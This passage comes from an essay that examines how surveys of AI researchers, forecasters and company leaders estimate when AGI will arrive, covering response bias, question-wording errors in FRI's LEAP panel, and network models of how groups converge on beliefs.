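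The calculation leaves out the much larger number who never opened the survey. They could have guessed its focus from the names of the team or from links to earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for their work on extinction risk, and response rates were similar for all the logos. In 2024 she asked people who declined to take part to give a reason. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them mentioned harm they expected from such research. She concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but thinks they are too few to matter much.

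Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply to the survey because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She guesses that it attracts junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard. Highly cited researchers were less likely to reply, which fits her guess. Their lower response probably doesn't change the forecast dates, though, because those who did reply gave similar forecasts to the rest.

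### Bias about risk is not bias about dates

Most of this dispute concerns the survey's results on extinction. Dietterich objects to how AI Impacts asks about risk. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation about human extinction. Grace's strongest reply is that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and that the median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject. Campaigners therefore can't have produced the result by turning up in large numbers.

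These points may not apply to timelines, because a survey can be biased about one subject and accurate about another. Between 2022 and 2023, the medians for the two extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated stayed at 5% and 10%, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years. Since opinions about risk and timing can change separately, even a good check on the extinction answers would be weak evidence of whether researchers who didn't reply expect HLMI in 2040 or 2080.

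There is less direct evidence on dates. It comes mainly from the checks on region, citations and experience, which showed little that would distort the aggregate by more than a year or two. Grace suggests a further experiment, paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the larger payment brought in reluctant researchers and their HLMI dates were much later, the ordinary sample's dates would be too early. There could still be a substantial bias in either direction, but nobody has shown that there is one.

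### A larger survey with a lower response rate

Grace compares her survey with a larger one from University College London, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the UCL team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI-related papers in an online repository. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 replies. Grace gives their response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for hers.

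That comparison is a little unfair. The 4,260 replies are 4.3% of the invitations, but they include only completed surveys from people who also ticked a consent box. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, and Grace's 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. If both teams counted only people who reached the end, the rates would be about 5% for O'Donovan's survey and 14% for Grace's. AI Impacts still had a much higher rate, and it also compared respondents with non-respondents, which Grace says the London team does not appear to have done.

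O'Donovan and colleagues concede that people interested in their questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. Their main complaint about ESPAI is that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the researchers' uncertainty. They instead used an open question to ask people what one thing about AI worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk.

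This is compatible with the ESPAI finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something close to it. A person may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. The two teams got very different pictures of the same profession largely because they asked about different things.

The London survey is even less useful for timelines. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team did not define AGI or specify a date, so someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2150 could both agree. The 24% who disagreed do support Dietterich's point that not every researcher assumes such machines will exist.

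### Twenty-three per cent of what?

A small slip in wording can change the meaning of a result, as with a question from 2025. Every month, FRI questions its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself.

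FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But it had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for the progress they had seen. After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid".

The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

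- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that the panel will most commonly say it was rapid?
- What share of the panel will say it was rapid?

To see why the first two differ, take a person who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She trusts the panel, but not completely. If progress is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If progress isn't rapid, she thinks there is still a 20% chance of that. The panel can therefore say "rapid" in two ways:

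- Progress is rapid and the panel recognises it: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207
- Progress is not rapid and the panel gets it wrong: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154

The total is 0.361, so she should put the chance that the panel says "rapid" at about 36%. Anyone who reported this as her belief about AI would overstate it by 13 percentage points. Her answer would be too high even if she didn't think the panel leaned towards "rapid". If she thought it had a 10% chance of being wrong either way, she would answer 28%. This is because when somebody thinks an event is unlikely, there are more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. Her answer would match her belief only if she thought the panel infallible, or if the two kinds of error cancelled out.

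Asking for a share of the panel changes the question again, because the share of experts who will say an event has happened is not the probability that it will happen. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, gives the example of an Icelandic volcano. Suppose you think there is a 51% chance that it will erupt by 2050, and someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has. Nearly all of them will say so if it has erupted and almost none will if it hasn't, so you wouldn't expect 51% in either case.

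A forecaster who has to give a single number must therefore combine the possible outcomes, and the best way of doing so depends on how FRI scores her. titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it were slow. FRI scores answers by squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, and the best answer under that rule is the weighted average:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21

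That is 37% of the panel. If FRI scored by the plain size of the error, the best answer would be the more likely outcome, 13. (titotal gives 20 and 11 for these two answers, but his starting numbers produce 21 and 13.) So a person whose beliefs about AI stay the same should give a different answer if the scoring rule changes.

People with different beliefs can also give the same answer, which is just as serious a problem because readers can't infer opinions about AI from the answer alone. One panelist may say 50% because she thinks there's an even chance of rapid progress and that the panel will be unanimous either way. Another may say 50% because he thinks the members will answer more or less at random, whatever happens.

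Most panelists probably didn't work through any of this. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI is asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had mistaken the question for one about probabilities. FRI made a similar mistake in its own report. The 23% is probably a mixture of answers to different questions, and it can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress, even though FRI has since corrected its description of the figure.

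FRI asked for forecasts of the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. Nobody could then score a direct forecast objectively, but anyone can count votes. Karger also argued that a vote forecast separates one stubborn person's opinion from what the group will think. He added that the report has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this error has no large effect on them. titotal accepts that the report doesn't depend on one question out of 18. He suggests asking for both the direct probability and something FRI can score, so that readers learn what panelists believe and FRI can still check their accuracy.

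### Where "slow" begins

Bouchard had a separate objection, which the correction does not address. FRI offered only three scenarios, and even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours by the end of 2030. It can also write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and resolve most customer complaints, while robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was close to AGI. She argued that putting it at the bottom of the scale could lead panelists to treat it as the least that might happen, and so raise their expectations generally.

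Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match. Someone who expected AI to stagnate could still predict votes for "slow", the closest option on the list. He agreed that FRI should have included the words "best matching" when it reported the results. He also said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and that other questions in the survey allow for much less progress.

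The "best matching" rule deals with the complaint that sceptics had nothing to choose, but not the complaint about anchoring, the tendency of a starting point to pull people's estimates towards it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, argued that the answers are evidence against a strong effect, because panelists expected only 28% of votes to go to "slow" and so can't have thought it an absurdly high floor. Bouchard replied that nobody can measure an effect of wording from a single version of a question. If 95% had gone to "slow", Tereick's side could have said that respondents had seen past the framing. She's right about the method, but her own suspicion is untested too. To test for anchoring, FRI would have to give half the panel a scale that starts with stagnation and compare the results.

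The exchange also showed how differently people read the same description. Murphy reported that some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Bouchard, in a comment on titotal's post, put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Two panelists who both predict votes for "slow" may therefore expect very different levels of AI progress.

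### Comparisons that hold up better

Changes over time in answers to the same question are more reliable than any single date, as long as the same kinds of people keep replying. If a question adds ten years to everyone's timeline, it will do so both this year and next, so the difference between the two results will still be right.

The shift in ESPAI between 2022 and 2023 passes several tests of this sort. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities version, AI Impacts found that the typical HLMI answer was about 12 years earlier in 2023, give or take roughly five years. The fixed-years group in 2023 gave later dates, but still put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for the combined 2022 sample. The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 probably explain little of the change, since respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample.

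In 2016 the team asked about HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, but used 10, 20 and 50 years for everything else. The difference was a mistake, but the team has kept it ever since so that the rounds remain comparable.

The direction of the change in forecasts is more certain than its size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 32 narrower tasks, which AI Impacts had described in almost the same words in both years, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Even the direction depends on the part of the forecast. From 2016 to 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the year for a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2027. "Researchers now expect AGI sooner" is therefore true of their central estimate over that period, but not of the early dates that matter most to the possibility claim.

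Comparing groups who answered the same question has a similar advantage. The 11-year difference between researchers educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere is more credible than either group's date, because both groups were given the same definitions and the same two question formats. But the comparison is reliable only if the groups understand the question equally well. FRI gave its scenario question to both experts and the public. If the public misread it more often, part of any gap between their answers would come from the misreading rather than from different expectations about AI.

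## Do forecasters and people inside AI companies give different dates?

Besides published researchers, people quote the heads of AI companies, trained forecasters and the writers of AI scenarios on when AGI will arrive. These groups' dates range from 2026 to the middle of the century, and few of them define AGI the same way. Still, people who sought out the subject of AGI have usually given earlier dates than experts whom a survey team picked for some other reason. This was already true in 2012, years before systems like ChatGPT existed.

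### Early surveys of different communities

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) report putting the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the same term with a much stricter definition. People who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford gave a median date of 2040. The 100 most cited authors in AI and members of the Greek AI association both gave 2050. Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom distrusted big claims about AI, gave 2048.

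The AGI enthusiasts were also much more likely to reply. About 65% did, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers, so they made up 42% of the respondents but only 20% of the people invited. The median for the whole sample was 2040, the same as theirs. That figure doesn't show that the other three groups gave dates eight or ten years later.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) suspected that AGI researchers were predisposed to early dates. In early 2017 he put the same question, with the same definition, to experts who did not specialise in AGI. The median date was 2061 for 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 for 101 robotics experts. It was 2039 for 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Müller and Bostrom's experts had given almost the same date as these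 lay readers.

Some of the difference between the two surveys' results may come from their format. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered a short list of dates and estimated the median from the answers. The comparison between Walsh's own groups avoids this problem, but his lay readers had just finished an article about a program that beat top poker players, and only those who were interested went on to take the survey. Their early date is therefore weak evidence of what the public at large expects.

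### What LEAP's panel expects

FRI's LEAP panel allows a better comparison because every group gets the same definition. When FRI introduced the panel in 2025, it had more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 119 people in AI policy and 76 from the AI industry. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

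The panel's AGI dates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI there means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
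- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same report describes a more capable system, one that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panelists probably answered this more detailed version.

FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists and, if so, when this would happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and a date of 2047.

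It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the middle of their forecast only on the assumption that AGI comes this century. Without that assumption, their answers imply roughly:

P(by 2039) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The date also includes any delay before panelists recognise AGI, because FRI again asked about the panel's votes, as it did in the scenario question that caused so much confusion. Even allowing for this delay, the typical LEAP expert does not expect near-term AGI but gives it a chance well above zero.

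The same people expect rapid progress on narrower work. METR, a research group, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. The median expert expected a system to succeed on eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Experts therefore expect AI to do a day's programming fairly reliably about 20 years before it meets FRI's definition of AGI. Someone who would call the system that does a day's programming AGI could share all of the experts' expectations and give 2030 as the date for AGI.

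FRI asked about AGI dates only in this round, so those answers can't show a trend, but it did repeat a question about how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are small, but because they come from the same people, they can't be due to newcomers with different opinions, whereas shifts in the AI Impacts surveys might be.

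Members' professions explain little of their disagreement. In the panel's first three rounds, FRI compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual members still disagree a great deal. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies had predicted.

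### Economists and AI specialists

A separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants divided 100% probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, which were much like LEAP's. The rapid scenario, which requires AI to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, is close to what most people mean by AGI.

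On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a combined figure for the moderate and rapid scenarios, which was 61% for economists, 62% for AI specialists, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. Forecasts differed far more within each group than between groups. For example, the middle half of the AI specialists gave the slow scenario between a 16.5% and a 60% chance.

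Economists in this study expected nearly the same progress in AI as the AI specialists did, but smaller consequences. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. Economists' reputation for doubting AI may therefore be exaggerated, since an economist who dismisses predictions of explosive economic growth may still think that very capable AI is coming soon.

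The study is weaker evidence about what people inside AI companies believe. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. They adjusted the economists' results to match the experience and location of those they had invited, but had too few AI specialists to adjust that group's results. The 27 industry participants came from companies that apply AI as well as companies that develop it. The scenario question has the same weakness as LEAP's, because respondents had to say what a panel of experts would decide.

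### Forecasters who choose AI and forecasters who don't

Superforecasters used to be further from AI experts in their forecasts. In 2022 FRI ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks, which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts entered, according to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, the charity Todd co-founded, reports that 33 superforecasters gave a median date of 2048 for a 25% chance of AGI (its table has 2047). In LEAP, superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that superforecasters now expect AGI considerably earlier than they did.

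The tournament used a definition from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The definition sets four tests, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict, because a system that could do any office job would fail if robots lagged behind. It also considers the definition too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to manage long projects or come up with original scientific ideas.

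Nearly 2,000 people have answered the Metaculus question. In 2020, their median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2026, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, but both dates had moved two years later over the previous year.

In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters, who also had an excellent record, gave a similar chance of AGI by a date nearly 20 years later. 80,000 Hours points out that Samotsvety is a selected group because of its interest in AI, and makes the same criticism of Metaculus. But ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own dates in 2022 were much later, so interest in AI can explain only part of the gap.

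Of these forecasters, the AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. It is a small organisation that published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might rapidly become superintelligent, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In November 2026 the project moved its timelines earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's view that the intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI improves itself, "will be happening in 2027 after all". The project now thinks AI is more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default.

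### What company heads and prominent sceptics have said

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have might arrive in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, possibly towards the earlier end of that range. The three men's dates are up to nine years apart, and Altman did not define AGI in his statement.

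It is hard to say whether such a forecast has come true if it doesn't define AGI. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's Astra model might begin the era of AGI. Only four months earlier, the LEAP panel, using a demanding definition, had forecast AGI for 2050.

People with close ties to the companies don't all speak of AGI as certain, either. In an interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless somebody slows development. That is an extraordinary claim about risk, but it also means he thinks this probably won't happen within the year.

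The best-known sceptics disagree with company heads about methods at least as much as about dates. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models alone can't reach human-level intelligence, but in October 2024 he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Both estimates are at the late end of what counts as near-term. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, a bet he could win even if it arrived in 2030. These statements all predate the AI systems of 2026.

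### How much two informed people share

In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with much longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel's summary gives Erdil's figure as about 20%, though in the conversation Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years.

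Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better software can drive progress almost by itself. Suppose a company has a fixed supply of computer chips, and its AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently. The company can then build better AI systems, which find further improvements. If each round makes the next one possible, the company might get ten years of progress in six months. If improvements become harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them, the process gradually stops. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give much credence to the loop continuing for many rounds. Kokotajlo thinks that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, that progress will then most likely accelerate a lot, and that the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing so much data to learn, will soon disappear.

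Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree completely about how good AI will be at research next year and still give very different forecasts, because they could disagree about whether the loop will keep going once it starts. If both gave a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research in time, Kokotajlo would need to think the loop at least 71% likely to keep going to reach 50% overall. Erdil would reach 15% if he thought it 21% likely.

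Comparing medians makes the disagreement look larger than comparing probabilities does. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These are different events, but the same problem arises with a single event. Someone who gives it a 51% chance by 2028 has a median of 2028 or earlier, while someone who gives it 20% by then may not reach 50% until 2040. A difference of about 30 percentage points can therefore put two medians more than a decade apart.

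Patel found that they agreed on far more than he had expected. Both consider the difference between their probabilities fairly small and think either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Even Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His view has also changed. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he had founded a company to automate work, put their timelines at 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

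The table puts these dates beside the latest result from AI Impacts, which Portfolio reported.

| Group or person | Date of forecast | What would have to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 2012–13 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 2013 | The same | 2050 |
| Authors at two AI conferences | 2017 | The same | 2061 |
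| Readers of The Conversation | 2017 | The same | 2039 |
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | 2022 | AI that passes Metaculus's four tests | 25% chance by 2048 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AI that passes Metaculus's four tests | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
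| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

### Information, selection and interest

Defenders of the early dates say that people inside the companies know more. If so, the people with the best access should give the earliest dates, and outsiders should move towards those dates as private information becomes public. Something like this happened in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that, judging by test scores, AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after the report, which Mother Jones calls the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm. Todd (2026),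 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also finds that company leaders' forecasts over the previous 18 months were only a little too optimistic.

But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors, so most readers had to trust the researchers' conclusion. thezvi thinks the report should have surprised nobody, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving, and he asks why people needed METR to tell them. If he's right, many forecasters revised their dates because they had started to believe the companies. That would be reasonable if METR had checked the companies' claims independently, but its critics question how far it can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on its cooperation.

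Self-selection can explain why AGI enthusiasts gave earlier dates in 2012, but private information can't, because no company then had a system that looked anything like AGI. If people work on AGI because they already expect it soon, they should give early dates before they join a company, and so should people who share their interest but have no inside access. The AGI conference attendees and the forecasters on Metaculus fit this prediction. Erdil is an exception, since he gave later dates than many academics and then went to work at Google DeepMind, but self-selection only has to be common, so one exception does little to refute it.

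Company heads who need to raise billions of dollars benefit if investors think AGI is near. If this financial interest, rather than inside information, explains their early dates, the dates they give in public should be earlier than those their staff give in a survey that publishes only group results. The LEAP results are consistent with this explanation, because industry members gave much the same forecasts as everyone else. They are also consistent with the information explanation, because only about a quarter of those industry members worked at the leading companies and could have seen the most advanced systems.

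Some of the evidence from November 2026 counts against the idea that self-interest fully explains the dates people give. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He would be unlikely to say that if he wanted to exaggerate. Kokotajlo no longer works for an AI company and still gives some of the earliest dates. His reputation is tied to 2027, as Marcus's is to doubting such forecasts. But Kokotajlo's words "after all" suggest that he had moved away from 2027 and then returned to it, which someone who only wanted to protect a famous prediction would have avoided.

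A survey could do much to separate these explanations by asking people for their timelines when they accept a job at a leading AI company, asking them again in confidence a year later, and comparing both answers with what they say in public. If selection is the main cause, the first answer will already be early. If staff learn something important at the company, their dates will move earlier during the year, and by more than those of similar people who took jobs elsewhere. If self-interest matters most, the public date will be earlier than the private one.

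## How can a social network make a divided field look united?

Self-selection, inside information and financial interest can each explain why particular people expect AGI soon. But a group can also look more united than it is, or become united without anyone learning anything new, because of who listens to whom. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have modeled several ways this can happen. Their models apply equally to a community whose members all seem to think AGI is a century away, and they don't by themselves show whether this is happening among people who discuss AGI.

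In the majority illusion, people misjudge how common an opinion is. Repeated averaging and information cascades produce real agreement, though not necessarily on the truth. People who have never spoken to each other can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same source.

### A minority that looks like a majority

Suppose ten people say publicly when they expect AGI. Two of them have large followings and say "soon", and the other eight say "late". Each of the eight follows the two well-known people and one of the other seven, so two of the three people they follow say "soon", although only 20% of the group do. Any of the eight could count correctly and still conclude that most people expect AGI soon.

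Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016), in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, gave this effect its name. They trace it to the friendship paradox, the finding that most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. This happens because a popular person appears on many people's lists of friends. Let p(k) be the share of people in a network who have k connections, and ⟨k⟩ the average number of connections. If you choose a connection at random and look at the person at one end of it, the chance that this person has k connections is:

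q(k) = k × p(k) / ⟨k⟩

Someone with ten times the average number of connections therefore appears ten times as often among other people's contacts as in a random sample, and so do her opinions. In the invented group, the two well-known people are 20% of the members but receive 16 of the 24 follows from the other eight.

Chance adds to the effect when people follow only a few others. If each person you follow has a probability s of saying "soon", and you follow three, the probability that most of them say it is:

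3s²(1 − s) + s³

When s is 20%, about 10% of people would see a false majority by chance alone. If popular people hold the opinion and raise s to two thirds, 74% would see one. Lerman and colleagues use a general version of this formula to predict the strength of the illusion in a given network.

They also simulated networks of 10,000 members, gave 5% of the members a trait, and counted how many of the rest saw it in more than half of their contacts. In the networks where connections were most unequal, 60–80% did. The illusion was stronger when popular members had the trait, and when they connected mainly to unpopular members.

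The team then used six real networks, including Twitter users, political blogs, emails at the energy company Enron and physicists who had written papers together. A computer moved the trait around each network until enough popular members had it. When 20% of members had the trait, as many as 60–70% of the members of the Twitter, blog and Enron networks could see it in most of their contacts. These figures show what is possible, not what people in those networks actually saw. The effect was weaker among the physicists, whose best-connected members tend to write papers with each other. Researchers may therefore get a less distorted view of their field from their co-authors than from social media.

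Small groups can have the same problem. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) uses a well-known map of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) shows that in some networks every member can be under a majority illusion at once, while in others no distribution of opinions can create the illusion for most members.

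The illusion among the ten people would disappear if each of the eight followed four peers instead of one, because only two of the six people in each feed would then say "soon". It could return if the eight judged by the number of posts rather than the number of people. If each well-known person posted ten times as often as a peer, 20 of every 24 posts in a feed would say "soon". The illusion would also return if the peers kept their doubts to themselves.

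A false majority can turn into a real one. Suppose people change their minds whenever more than half of those they follow disagree with them. All eight would switch to "soon" at once, and anyone who surveyed the group afterwards would find it unanimous.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

People rarely switch all at once like this. More often, someone who hears a different date from a person she respects moves part of the way towards it. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied what happens when everybody does this repeatedly. They use a rule that they credit largely to Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. If x(t) is the list of everyone's estimates in round t, the next round's estimates are:

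x(t+1) = Wx(t)

W is a table of weights. Each person has a row showing how much she trusts everyone, including herself, and the weights in each row add up to 1. Her new estimate is the average of everyone's previous estimates, weighted by her row.

Take a hub, a person everyone listens to, who expects AGI in 2028, and ten followers who all expect it in 2050. The hub gives a weight of 0.9 to her own opinion and 0.1 to the ten followers together. Each follower gives 0.5 to the hub and 0.5 to himself. Every round of averaging cuts the gap between the hub and her followers to 40% of what it was:

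| Round | Hub | Each follower | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2028.0 | 2050.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 2030.2 | 2039.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 2031.1 | 2034.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2031.4 | 2032.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2031.6 | 2032.1 | 0.6 |

The date they settle on depends on how much each side trusts the other. The hub's share of influence is the weight each follower gives her, divided by the sum of that weight and the weight she gives the followers:

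0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6

The followers share the remaining sixth. The final date is therefore:

5/6 × 2028 + 1/6 × 2050 ≈ 2031.7

The plain average of the eleven initial opinions was 2048. The group has moved more than 16 years away from it, although nobody has found new evidence about AGI. Even with a thousand followers, the hub would still have five sixths of the influence as long as she gave them a total weight of 0.1.

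Golub and Jackson ask when a crowd that behaves like this will end up near the truth. They assume that everyone starts with an independent estimate that may be wrong but is right on average. A large crowd then settles on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. They call such a crowd wise. If one person keeps a fixed share of influence, that person's error never averages out. If everyone keeps giving a small group a fixed share of attention, even indirectly, the group's errors don't average out either.

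When all attention is mutual and people divide theirs equally among their contacts, a person's influence is her number of contacts divided by the total for everyone in the network. The crowd can then fail to be wise only if some people are too popular.

In other networks, follower counts can be a very poor measure of influence. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each gives most of her attention to the person in front and a little to the person behind. The person at the front mostly trusts herself. If the split is 90% to 10% and the line is long, she has about 89% of the influence over the line, even though only one other person listens to her directly. Similarly, a little-known researcher could have more influence than a famous writer who trusts her.

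In this model, how quickly a crowd agrees has nothing to do with how accurate it is, so quick agreement isn't a sign of clear evidence. A crowd agrees after one round if everyone trusts everyone equally, and a large crowd of this kind is wise. It also agrees after one round if everyone listens only to one person, but then everyone adopts whatever that person happened to think.

The model assumes that people never change whom they trust and don't notice when the same information reaches them twice by different routes. In reality, a follower who realised that his friends were all repeating the hub would discount what they said. In the model, almost any connected group also ends up agreeing completely, whereas real disagreements can last for decades. Golub and Jackson point out that groups divided into inward-looking factions agree very slowly, which may explain part of the gap.

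### Why a rational person may ignore her own evidence

A group might still go wrong even if its members reason better than DeGroot's naive averagers. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model in which everyone reasons perfectly and nobody wants to conform for its own sake, but people can still all follow each other into a mistake.

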